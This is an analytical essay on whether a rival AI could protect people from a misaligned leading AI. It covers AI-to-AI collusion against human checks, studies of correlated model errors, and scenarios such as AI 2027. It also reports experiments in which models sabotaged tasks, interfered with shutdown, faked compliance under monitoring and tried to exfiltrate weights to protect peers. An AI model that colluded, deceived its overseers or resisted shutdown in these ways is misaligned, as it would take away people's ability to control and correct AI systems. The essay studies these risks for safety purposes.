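The blog Bayesian Investor, replying to Yudkowsky and to a more optimistic book from the Foresight Institute, makes a less one-sided comparison between people living among AIs and cats living among humans. Cats have persuaded humans to feed them, pet them and often pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to spay cats, and cats can't take part in that decision. People living among closely cooperating AIs might likewise be comfortable but have no say in the decisions that affect them most.

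### Points 34 and 35

Yudkowsky made the argument earlier, in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on why he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, to end in disaster. In point 34 of the edited version on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he imagines humanity alongside twenty superintelligences with different goals. He thinks the natural result is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

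Point 35 concerns developers who set one AI to check another. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that secretly wants to make staples designs microscopic machines, and an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips checks the designs. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it can accept the offer without any messages passing between them.

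Yudkowsky also gives a simpler version. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, and a superhuman checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Developers couldn't prevent this by cutting off communication between the two, because the checker has to read the design to do its job.

Both bargains require the checker to know what will happen after the two AIs have won, when the designer might prefer to keep everything. Bayesian Investor doubts that the checker can easily know this. An AI's values may not take the form of an explicit formula that another AI can read, and an AI might lie about which code it is running. Evolution also selected humans heavily for the ability to model other humans, while developers will probably put less emphasis on that skill in AIs. Bayesian Investor therefore thinks such close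 cooperation is unlikely while AIs are near human level, but can't predict how long it will be delayed and is unsure what people would gain from the delay.

### What the argument needs

Applied to a leading AI and its closest rival, the argument has four premises:

- Both AIs are misaligned.
- People have too little power for either AI to need them.
- Each AI can rely on the other's promises.
- Both would rather make a deal than fight.

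The easiest of these claims to accept is that the AIs would prefer a deal. Two AIs have something to offer each other unless whatever helps one harms the other equally, as when one wants as many paperclips as possible and the other as few as possible. Most pairs of goals are not opposed in that way, and a war would destroy resources that both could use. It is harder to say how two AIs of unequal strength would divide those resources.

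How weak people are depends on the timing. Today people own the data centres and power stations and command the armies, so an AI that wants control of these needs either people's consent or a way to take control without it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a later stage, when people no longer have that leverage.

The least tested premise is that each AI can rely on the other's promises. Nobody has publicly shown one advanced AI reading another's goals from its parameters, which the leading companies mostly keep secret from competitors. The capability gap makes this harder. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude people from the deal because people couldn't recognise a design that would cheat them. A second-best AI that is far enough behind the leader would have the same problem. The leader could inspect it thoroughly, but it would learn little about the leader. It would then have good reason to refuse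 the deal, although it might be fooled into accepting.

### If one AI fails, does the other?

An aligned second-best AI has no reason to accept such a deal, but many people who work on AI safety think AIs will probably end up misaligned unless developers make a massive effort. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that there is "no particularly compelling argument" that AIs will be misaligned by default. He still thinks misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work to prevent it.

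People need a defender only if the leading AI is misaligned, so the relevant number is the chance that the second-best AI is misaligned *given that the leader is*. Suppose each AI has a 20% chance of being misaligned. If their failures are independent, the chance that both are misaligned is 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If misalignment in one raises the other's chance of misalignment to 70%, the chance that both are misaligned is 14% (0.2 × 0.7).

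| Outcome | Independent failures | Linked failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both aligned | 64% | 74% |
| Only the leading AI misaligned | 16% | 6% |
| Only the second-best AI misaligned | 16% | 6% |
| Both misaligned | 4% | 14% |

Linked failures make it more likely that neither AI is misaligned. But if the leader is misaligned, they reduce the chance that its rival is aligned from 80% to 30%.

Adding more AIs may not help much. The linked figures would arise if all developers shared a flaw in their methods that had about a 13.5% chance of making every AI misaligned, and if each AI otherwise had a 7.5% chance of going wrong by itself. If ten AIs each had an independent 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance that all ten were would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With the shared flaw, that chance stays above about 13.5% however many AIs are added. Wenger's view that the odds improve as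 the number of superintelligences grows therefore depends heavily on their failures being independent. Bayesian Investor considers a similar hope, that random errors in many AIs' values would average out to something people want, and calls it "wildly optimistic" to expect mostly uncorrelated errors.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Nobody knows how strongly misalignment in one advanced AI predicts misalignment in another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) measures whether language models get the same test questions wrong, which is easier to determine.

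Simply counting how often two models agree would be misleading, because accurate models agree often by chance. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are unrelated, both are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so their results match on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

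If the two models' results match on 91% of questions, the score is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Goel and colleagues kept this formula but changed how they calculated agreement. Their measure, CAPA, treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

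The researchers first tested whether models judge each other fairly. They had nine models mark 39 models' written answers to questions drawn from a set of 8,707, without an answer key. They used a multiple-choice version of the same questions to measure how similar the models' mistakes were. All nine judges tended to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation averaged 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model right 67% of the time, although the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% against 41%.

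The researchers also trained stronger models on examples labeled by weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. They improved most on tasks where the two models had made different mistakes before this training, so a weaker AI can be most useful when it gets things right that the stronger one gets wrong.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Worryingly, the more accurate the models were, the more alike their mistakes were. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models with additional training to follow instructions.

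This suggests a trade-off for a second-best AI. People want it to be close enough to the leader in capability to help, but a close rival is more likely to miss the same things. Getting it from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, since the comparison across the 130 models was between models from different developers.

The study measured mistakes on multiple-choice tests, not goals. Two AIs could make all the same mistakes and both be aligned, or make entirely different mistakes and both be misaligned. The results make it less safe to assume that AIs fail independently, but they don't show whether the right figure for linked misalignment is 70%, 25% or something else.

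### Models that protect each other

In a more direct experiment, *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested how eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, handled a task that would lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers told each model about its past interactions with the other model but never asked it to protect that model. Fortune (2026) reported on an earlier version of the study, in which researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested seven models.

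All eight models sometimes protected the other model anyway. They introduced deliberate errors into their work, interfered with the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or tried to copy the other model's parameters to another server. They protected even models they recognised as uncooperative, though they protected cooperative ones more often, at rates as high as 99%. They also resisted their own shutdown more strongly when another model was present.

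If a leading AI turned against people, an obvious response would be to switch it off, perhaps with the second-best AI's help. The experiment gives reason to worry that the second-best AI would sabotage the shutdown, even without the sophisticated bargain that Yudkowsky describes. But 99% was the highest rate, not a typical one, and the researchers had designed the situations to bring out this behaviour if it existed. Protecting another model from shutdown is also very different from joining its attack on people. The models may have been imitating the loyalty common in human writing, and if so, they might behave differently towards a model that was killing people.

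The experiment also doesn't show whether a model would report another model it caught planning harm. A good test would offer the first model something in return for staying silent, since the argument is about AIs that stand to gain from a deal.

### Making collusion difficult

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AIs from colluding even if the AIs are superintelligent and untrustworthy. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) set out an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as an agent with its own goals. AI Prospects' *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the section on collusion with comments from 2025. Drexler would divide large tasks among many systems. Some AIs would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would use this advice to choose between the plans. Specialised AIs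 would then carry out the work in small steps while others monitored it.

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The last column of the table below applies them to a leading AI and a second-best AI run by different companies.

| | Easier | Harder | Two rival AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many | Two |
| Effect of one defector | The plan survives | The plan fails | Often fatal to the plan |
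| Histories and goals | Similar | Different or opposed | Different goals, perhaps similar training |
| Communication | Free | Limited to narrow channels | Hard to limit |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | One-off and hard to observe | Repeated and partly visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Shared | Incomplete | Largely shared |

Within its own systems, a developer can create many of the conditions that make collusion harder. For instance, it could have ten AIs review each plan, so that any one reviewer could expose a fault. But extra reviewers add little if they all fail in the same way, so the diversity that Drexler recommends is essential. Goel and colleagues' findings suggest that such diversity may become harder to find as models improve.

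Two rival AIs from different companies meet fewer of the harder conditions. Drexler's reasoning supports using a panel of varied checkers, each with a narrow job, much more than trusting a single second-best AI with broad powers.

Yudkowsky and Soares would not trust the panel either. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, another answer from their supplement, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths who belong to warring factions. The children pay informers from a chest of treasure, which works until the sociopaths are able to seize the chest. An AI would be most tempted to seize power just before people built an aligned superintelligence, because it might not get another chance.

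Drexler and his critics disagree partly about what people will build. A system that answers one question, remembers nothing and has no ambitions beyond the task has nothing to gain from siding with other AIs, unlike Yudkowsky's paperclip-maker, which cares about the whole future. Drexler's case is strongest if developers build only the limited kind. Bayesian Investor thinks the drawbacks of limiting systems this way are bearable but doubts that typical software developers would choose to accept them, and puts the chance at 50% that Drexler's ideas would give people enough time to use superintelligent advice to create something more stable.

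Events in 2026 have also shown how hard it can be to limit communication. In *Import AI 472*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) discusses AI agents that built their own message board, as agents did when they joined forces against Hugging Face in July. He expects agents to create such channels more often as they become more capable. These message boards involved OpenAI's own agents, so they are weak evidence that AIs from rival companies would ally. But they show that a developer can't assume the channels in Drexler's design will stay narrow.

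### Giving AIs something to lose

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and his co-author Simon Goldstein propose changing what AIs gain by cooperating with people. Salib explains the idea in Filan's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and a company that discovers its AI is misaligned will probably retrain it or shut it down. Either would leave the AI with almost nothing it wants, so it has a reason to escape. If it gets caught, it can expect the whole legal system to support shutting it down, so it also has a reason to disempower people as decisively as it can.

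Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. People and AIs would both be better off leaving each other alone, but each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. They propose giving sufficiently capable AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue over harm.

Salib has in mind contracts for ordinary trade between people and AIs, such as computing time in exchange for a cure for one kind of cancer. Courts can enforce these contracts, but no court would survive to enforce a contract not to wipe each other out. Each trade also leaves both sides with a reason to make another. If a year's trade is worth 1 to an AI and there is always a 90% chance that it continues for another year, the relationship is worth 10. A war with a prize of 50 and a 10% chance of success is worth 5, so the AI does better to keep trading. At a 50% chance of success, the war is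 worth 25, and trade no longer prevents it. Salib accepts this limit. If an AI is so strong that it has nothing to fear from people, the prisoner's dilemma disappears, although the value of continued trade with people might still restrain it.

Salib and Goldstein's basic model has people on one side and AIs on the other, but the same rights might also affect which side a misaligned second-best AI chooses. If human courts protected its savings and contracts, it could lose them in a takeover by the leading AI. The leader could promise to respect its property afterwards, as in Yudkowsky and Soares's account, so the second-best AI would have to decide whether to trust that promise or the courts. If it couldn't inspect the leader well enough to tell whether the promise would be kept, the courts might be the safer choice, provided that people and the second-best AI together were strong enough to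 keep them running. But the second-best AI could also spend its savings on computing power, which would make it more dangerous if it sided with the leader.

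## When the weaker power makes a deal: AI 2027 and two treaties

A second-best AI that would probably lose a fight can still make the fight damaging for the leading AI. The leading AI may then prefer to offer it concessions, and both may end up with more than they would have after a war. What people get depends largely on whether either AI aims to benefit them.

The best-known story of such a deal is *AI 2027*, the April 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and their colleagues that Buterin criticised. It is fiction written to explore a forecast, and it follows two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A scenario like this can show that a chain of events is coherent, but it is no evidence that real AIs would make deals, because its AIs do whatever the writers thought likely.

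### The two endings

The story splits in October 2027, when OpenBrain's staff find signs that their best AI, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. By early 2028 DeepCent's AI, DeepCent-2, has worked out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. The two AIs want somewhat different things, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each warns its own country's generals about the other country's weapons, and both countries put their AIs in charge of new factories and armies. In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. The public believes Consensus-1 wants America and China to flourish, but it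 has inherited the goals of the two AIs that designed it and has no rival.

For a while people benefit from this, getting cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income. Then Consensus-1 kills them because it wants the land they live on. *AI 2027* doesn't describe how the two AIs divided what they gained, though a footnote mentions that the world Consensus-1 builds also reflects the Chinese side's goals.

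In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and starts again with AIs whose reasoning humans can read. OpenBrain loses its lead by starting again, but the US government arranges for it to take over most of the computing power of five American competitors. By April 2028, OpenBrain has Safer-4, which is superhuman and aligned. DeepCent suspects its own AI is misaligned but won't slow down to find out.

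That July, *AI 2027* has DeepCent-2 contact Safer-4 behind China's back. DeepCent-2 admits that it cares nothing for China and asks for an offer. Safer-4 and the Americans are stronger, so they get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 lets Safer-4 do almost anything it likes with Earth, and for an extra few percent it would accept the overthrow of the Chinese government. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a decoy treaty. Around 2030 a bloodless coup brings down the Chinese government, and people begin to settle the solar system under a world government that the United States controls. The story leaves open whether the committee that controls Safer-4 ever gives up its power.

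DeepCent-2 protects nobody in either ending, and it betrays the country that built it in the second ending. People survive in that ending because the stronger AI asks for Earth on their behalf and DeepCent-2 cares little about keeping it. In the race ending, neither AI asks for Earth on people's behalf, and an AI with no special interest in Earth will still build factories on it if nobody else claims it.

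### What a settlement is worth

Political scientists have a standard model of why two sides would settle. Fighting is destructive and risky, so *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that there is some settlement both sides prefer to war under very broad conditions, even if one side is much stronger.

Call everything the two AIs are competing for 1. Let *p* be the leader's chance of winning a war, *c*₁ the cost of the war to the leader and *c*₂ the cost to the second-best AI. The leader prefers any settlement that gives it more than *p* − *c*₁. The second-best AI prefers any settlement in which the leader gets less than *p* + *c*₂. So both prefer peace whenever the leader's share lies between

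*p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂

Suppose the leader would win a war with probability 0.8 and each side would lose 0.1 of what is at stake by fighting. War is then worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 to the leader and 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to the second-best AI. Fighting would destroy the remaining 0.2, which the AIs can share if they keep the peace, so any settlement that gives the second-best AI between 0.1 and 0.3 leaves both better off. The model doesn't determine where in that range they settle. If they split the 0.2 equally, the second-best AI gets 0.1 on top of the 0.1 it could expect from war, for a total of 0.2, even though it would probably lose a war.

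If the second-best AI is aligned, that share is people's share too. If the AIs are dividing the solar system, even a tenth of it, the bottom of the range, would be vastly more than people need to survive, since Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. As with deterrence, the possibility of a deal makes the third of the five conditions, being able enough, easier to meet, because the defender only has to be dangerous enough that the leader would rather give up a share than fight.

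But under these assumptions, the second-best AI's threat to fight is believable only if it has at least a 10% chance of winning, which corresponds to a gap of about 380 points on the chess scale. If its chance falls to 5%, war is worth 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05 to it, so it would rather take nothing than fight. A leader that knows this doesn't need to offer it anything.

### An aligned AI has more to lose

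One side may fear war more than the other. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also produced AI 2027, the leading AI is aligned and two weaker ones are misaligned. The aligned AI, Elara-3, works for the United States. Of the misaligned AIs, Agent-4 has escaped and now runs in more than a dozen countries, and its ally Deep-2 has great influence over China's government and weapons. They put their chance of taking over at only 10%, but threaten to try anyway, with conventional and biological weapons, unless Elara-3 agrees to share the universe.

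Elara-3 keeps Earth and settles for 25% of space, while the weaker AIs split the other 75%. They can demand so much because Elara-3 cares about the people a war would kill and would rather have a smaller share for certain than risk losing everything.

Fearon's formula gives a rough estimate of how much damage Elara-3 must expect from the war. The most a weaker side can get is its chance of winning plus the damage that fighting would do to the stronger side. For that total to reach 0.75 when the chance is 0.10, the damage must be at least 0.65. Elara-3 behaves as if even a victory would destroy about two-thirds of everything it values, which is not absurd if the war would include engineered plagues.

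Kokotajlo finds the scenario a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, but he says similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises.

The scenario should worry anyone who hopes for an aligned runner-up. If the positions were reversed, and the aligned AI had a 20% chance of winning and put the harm from war at 0.65, war would be worth 0.2 − 0.65 = −0.45 to it. It would accept almost any terms that left people alive, and would fight only if the leader meant to kill everyone regardless, because it would then have little left to lose. A ruthless leader that understood this could offer people bare survival and keep the rest. Caring about people therefore makes an AI a good protector but a weak negotiator, unless the leader also has something it badly wants to keep out of a war.

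### Why a deal may not hold

If a settlement is nearly always available, wars should be rare. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, divides the usual explanations for why wars still happen into two kinds. Either the sides lack information about each other, or they can't commit to the deal. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that both problems would be unusually bad between AIs and people. Most of his reasons also apply to a leading AI and its nearest rival.

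A deal can fail because the two sides disagree about who would win a war. Suppose the leader believes it has a 90% chance of winning, the second-best AI believes its own chance is 40%, and war would reduce each side's expected share by 0.1. The leader will insist on at least 0.8 and its rival on at least 0.3. Those demands add up to 1.1, more than the whole, so no division satisfies both. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are likely because test scores are a poor guide to who would win, nobody has fought a war of this kind before, and both sides gain by bluffing. Two AIs might judge each other better than people could judge either, but a cleverer AI can also hide more. In the 2026 scenario, the US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for misalignment. Agent-4 tampers with its own records beforehand, and the human scientists can't tell from the results which AI to believe.

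The commitment problem is harder to fix. A leader that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to impose terms that favor it more. Suppose the two AIs are dividing resources that arrive in equal amounts over twenty years. If they fought now, each side would lose two years' worth, and the second-best AI would have a 20% chance of winning, so it could expect 0.2 × 20 − 2 = 2 years' worth from fighting. But in a year the leader will be unbeatable. Before then, the leader can hand over at most one year's worth, so the second-best AI does better to attack at once.

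Both AIs would be better off if the leader gave its rival 15% of the resources every year. That would be worth 3 years' resources to the second-best AI and 17 to the leader, which could expect only 14 from a war. The deal fails because the second-best AI expects that the leader would have no reason to keep giving after the first year.

Whether a deal can keep the peace depends heavily on how fast the balance shifts. If the second-best AI's chance fell only to 16% and stayed there, it could still threaten a war worth 1.04 years' resources at the start of the second year. Nearly all of the first year's resources would then be enough to keep the peace. Goldstein cites a later paper by Fearon for the point that rational rivals may be able to bargain through a gradual shift. But he expects AI to produce sudden shifts, as new abilities appear abruptly in larger systems and AIs improve themselves.

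This gives even a well-meaning second-best AI a reason to start a war. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before Iraq could build a weapon with it. An aligned AI that expected to be helpless by next year might reason the same way, and the people it meant to protect would be caught in the war.

Some bargains also change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights, high ground that would give a military advantage to whichever side held it. Computing power is similar. If two AIs split the world's chips 80 to 20, the side with 80 can use them to improve itself and then try to take the other 20.

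### A treaty that enforces itself

In AI 2027, the two AIs address the commitment problem by designing Consensus-1, a new AI whose first priority is to carry out their agreement. Both countries gradually replace their old AIs and chips with it. Neither side has to trust the other. If one side breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight both its opponent and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI.

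This requires the AIs to know how to give another AI exactly the goals they choose, which nobody can do today. It also takes time. In the 2026 scenario, the new chips take most of a year to make, and until enough of them exist, governments keep the peace by shutting down about 90% of the world's AI computing power. Even afterwards, the AIs aren't certain that Consensus-1 has the goals they intended.

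How well a self-enforcing treaty protects people depends on its terms. In the race ending of AI 2027, the treaty works perfectly, and no rival AI is left to object when Consensus-1 turns on people.

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would shrink the shifts in power. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now favour slowing down too, mainly to leave time to solve alignment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes their newer scenario, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes their call for a "verified slowdown".

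Distrust doesn't always rule out a settlement. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, notes that the Allies demanded unconditional surrender from January 1943 largely because they thought no deal with Hitler would be enforceable. But he adds that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which makes it hard to explain those conflicts by distrust alone.

### What people could bargain with

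If the second-best AI is misaligned, people get a share only if they can change the odds of who would win a war. Suppose people still run the power stations, and their help would raise the second-best AI's chance of winning from 20% to 35%. War would then be worth 0.25 to it instead of 0.1, so it could give people up to 0.15 for their help. The leader would lose the same 0.15, so it might offer as much to keep them neutral. People could seek offers from both.

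People would have to get whatever a deal promised them while their help still mattered. Once the AIs can run the power stations themselves, they can leave people out of any agreement, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

People may also compete with each other for an AI's help. A footnote to AI 2027 compares a rogue AI that allies with America's adversaries to Hernán Cortés, who destroyed the Aztec capital with an army drawn mostly from its Native rivals, including Tlaxcala. In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 wins over governments by offering them protection from the United States.

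### The Haudenosaunee between two empires

The Haudenosaunee, whom the French called the Iroquois, spent much of the eighteenth century in this position. They were a confederacy of five nations, later six, south of Lake Ontario, between French Canada and the British colonies. In 1701 they made peace with France at Montreal, promised to stay neutral in its wars with England, and renewed their ties with the English at Albany. For half a century both empires courted them with gifts and trade because each feared they would join the other.

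The arrangement depended on France remaining a rival to Britain, because that rivalry gave the Haudenosaunee confederacy its bargaining power. In 1759 Haudenosaunee warriors joined the British siege of Fort Niagara, helping Britain conquer Canada by the end of 1760.

France then settled, as a weaker power does in Fearon's model. It had already promised Spain its land west of the Mississippi. In the Treaty of Paris of 1763, it ceded Canada and its claims east of the river, except New Orleans, to Britain. In return, it recovered the sugar islands of Guadeloupe and Martinique and kept fishing rights off Newfoundland. Much of the land it signed away was home to its Native allies, who had no part in the treaty. Like DeepCent-2, France gave up something it valued less than its allies did.

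Those allies could still make British rule difficult. In 1763, Native nations around the Great Lakes, joined by some of the Seneca, captured a string of British forts. That October, Britain forbade its colonists to settle west of the Appalachians. Officials had begun planning the ban before the uprising, but the uprising sped up their work. Many settlers ignored the ban.

The same thing happened twenty years later, after the American War of Independence. Most of the Mohawk, Seneca, Cayuga and Onondaga had sided with Britain, while most of the Oneida and Tuscarora had sided with the Americans. The Treaty of Paris of 1783 gave the United States the land as far as the Mississippi and did not mention Britain's Native allies. Britain did value these allies a little, and it later granted some of them land in Canada. Although the Oneida had backed the winners, New York State acquired most of their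 land within a few years.

### Siam

Siam, now Thailand, did better. In the late nineteenth century it lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and either empire could have defeated it. Britain did not fight for Siam when French gunboats forced their way up the river to Bangkok in 1893, and Siam gave up its claims east of the Mekong.

But in 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river valley without the other's consent. Siam took no part in that agreement either. It was safer afterwards because both empires preferred a country between them to a shared border. Siam also had a government that could keep order and honour trade treaties, so conquest offered the empires less than it would have elsewhere. It still had to give up territory to stay independent, ceding Cambodian provinces to France in 1907 and four Malay states to Britain in 1909.

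Two rivals can therefore protect a third party without caring about it, if each gains from its survival. Lying between rivals does not guarantee that protection. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland, which lay between them, in three stages from 1772 to 1795. Siam's protection failed when a stronger power, Japan, invaded in December 1941, and the Siamese government gave way within hours.

### Where the analogy breaks down

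We can't tell from these cases how often a weaker party survives, because there are only a few and they were chosen for their resemblance to the problem. A contest between AIs also differs from them, mostly in ways that make people's position worse.

The empires needed people. Britain and France wanted Native hunters and warriors, and British merchants wanted Siamese rice. AIs with robot factories might not want anything that people could supply. They also wouldn't need a populated country as a buffer, because an empty strip of land or a monitored network would work.

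European powers also stayed rivals after they made peace. France lost Canada in 1763 and was at war with Britain again by 1778, which gave smaller nations new chances to bargain. Two AIs that merged into something like Consensus-1 would give people no such chance. The Haudenosaunee also had about sixty years, between the peace of 1701 and the fall of Canada, to learn how to handle two empires, whereas people in AI 2027 lose any plausible chance of control about four months after the first superhuman AI researcher appears.

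The Haudenosaunee had no say in what the king of France wanted, but developers have some influence over what the second-best AI wants, which gives people one advantage. If developers can make it value people's survival before it starts to negotiate, it will represent people in the negotiations even when they have nothing left to offer.

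## A model of a follower that trails the leader

A leading AI might attack before its nearest rival is ready to bargain or fight. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this race in a draft paper, *The polarity problem*. Their Lag-Attack-Defence model uses only a few lengths of time to show how far behind a second-best AI can be and still survive.

The model has a leader and a follower. Each goes through a "takeoff", which begins when the AI comes into existence and ends once it is pursuing its goals autonomously and can plan and carry out an attack or a defence. There are four durations:

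- Takeoff time (TT) is how long that process lasts, and is the same for both AIs.
- Lag time (LT) runs from the start of the leader's takeoff to the start of the follower's.
- Attack time (AT) is how long the leader needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long the follower needs after takeoff to plan and complete a defence.

An attack permanently disables a follower that has not finished its defence, but a finished defence always holds.

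Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the leader can attack at TT + AT, and the follower's defence is ready at LT + TT + DT. The leader wins if the attack comes first:

TT + AT < LT + TT + DT

Takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels:

AT < LT + DT

Two AIs that each take five years to take off are therefore in the same position as two that each take five days, if the other three durations are the same. The follower has to defend faster than the leader attacks, because it has to make up the lag. If attack and defence both take 30 days and the lag is one day, the attack arrives a day before the defence is ready.

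Takeoff time no longer cancels out if one AI needs more of it than the other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention the "alignment tax", the burden of the extra constraints that alignment puts on a system. If a careful developer starts on the same day as a careless one but spends 40 more days on testing, its AI is in effect 40 days behind. Kokotajlo had the same worry about companies that worked to align their AIs.

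### From durations to probabilities

Nobody knows how long these things would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model each duration with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. They give two examples, in which the numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | About 0.3% |

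If the unit is days, the follower in the second example is ready 12 days early on average (30 − 15 − 3). The standard deviation of that margin is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin is at least 2.75 standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

Both results are decisive because the standard deviations are small. If the averages stayed the same but the lag and the attack each had a standard deviation of 10 days, the leader's chance in the second example would rise from 0.3% to about 20%. Nobody can predict to within a few days how long a superhuman AI would need for an attack, so the model is more useful for comparing durations than for producing probabilities.

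A rougher method uses only the order of the three durations. If attack time is not the longest, the leader wins, because either the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine someone who expects a lag of months, attacks that take days and defences that take about half as long as attacks. They suggest this person might give a total probability of 92% to the orderings in which attack time is not the longest. This is a minimum for the leader's chance of winning, because the leader could also win in some cases where attack time is the longest. For example, a lag of 6 days and a defence of 5 days together outlast an attack of 10 days.

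Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the leader will usually be fast enough, partly because attack seems easier than defence in cybersecurity when both sides invest little. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* argues that several AIs are more likely to share power, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware limits growth and competitors are close together. In the model, these three points are reasons to expect slow attacks and short lags.

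### Why several winners might be better

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that several superhuman AIs would be safer for people than one, so they hope the follower survives. They support this judgment with the thought experiment in which 10% of AIs are aligned. They also argue that people might survive among mostly misaligned AIs by joining a coalition, as small states gain influence through alliances.

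Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's main reservation is that a long, indecisive war between AIs could kill people even if many of the AIs were on people's side. They accept that if such wars are likely enough, people might be safer gambling on a single AI. Suppose that gamble has a 10% chance of going well, and that people have a 30% chance of surviving among several AIs if there is no long war and no chance if there is one. Several AIs are then the better choice only if the chance of a long war is below two-thirds, since 0.3 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.1.

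But the follower in this model succeeds if it secures its own computers, even if it does nothing to protect anyone else. The leader could also attack people and leave the follower alone, for instance with a disease that leaves the data centres running, as in Wenger's case. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein don't recommend their model for conflicts between AIs and people. People have no takeoff or lag, and disempowering them would probably be more like a conventional war than a cyberattack. The model therefore tests only whether a second-best AI would survive to help people, which is just part of what they need from it.

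### How far behind are today's followers?

No current model is known to be a power-seeking AI of the kind the draft describes, but the lags between current models give a rough idea of how close competitors might be.

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. They compared models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. For each day, they took the best open-weight model and counted back to the last date on which the record-holder was not clearly better. This standard was lenient, because the open-weight model only had to come out ahead in 5% of recalculations from randomly resampled test results. When it had to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

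The average score gap was 8 points. Epoch AI also finds that the record score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress, which is closer to the stricter estimate.

The real lag may be even longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones. *How far behind are open models?* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's four-month lag, the real lag would be nearly eight months.

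*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measures the lag in hacking ability by comparing two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months before. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind, and V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that had not been among the best at hacking even when new. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so followers were catching up in hacking. On Epoch's general index, however, the average lag had grown slightly, from three months to four.

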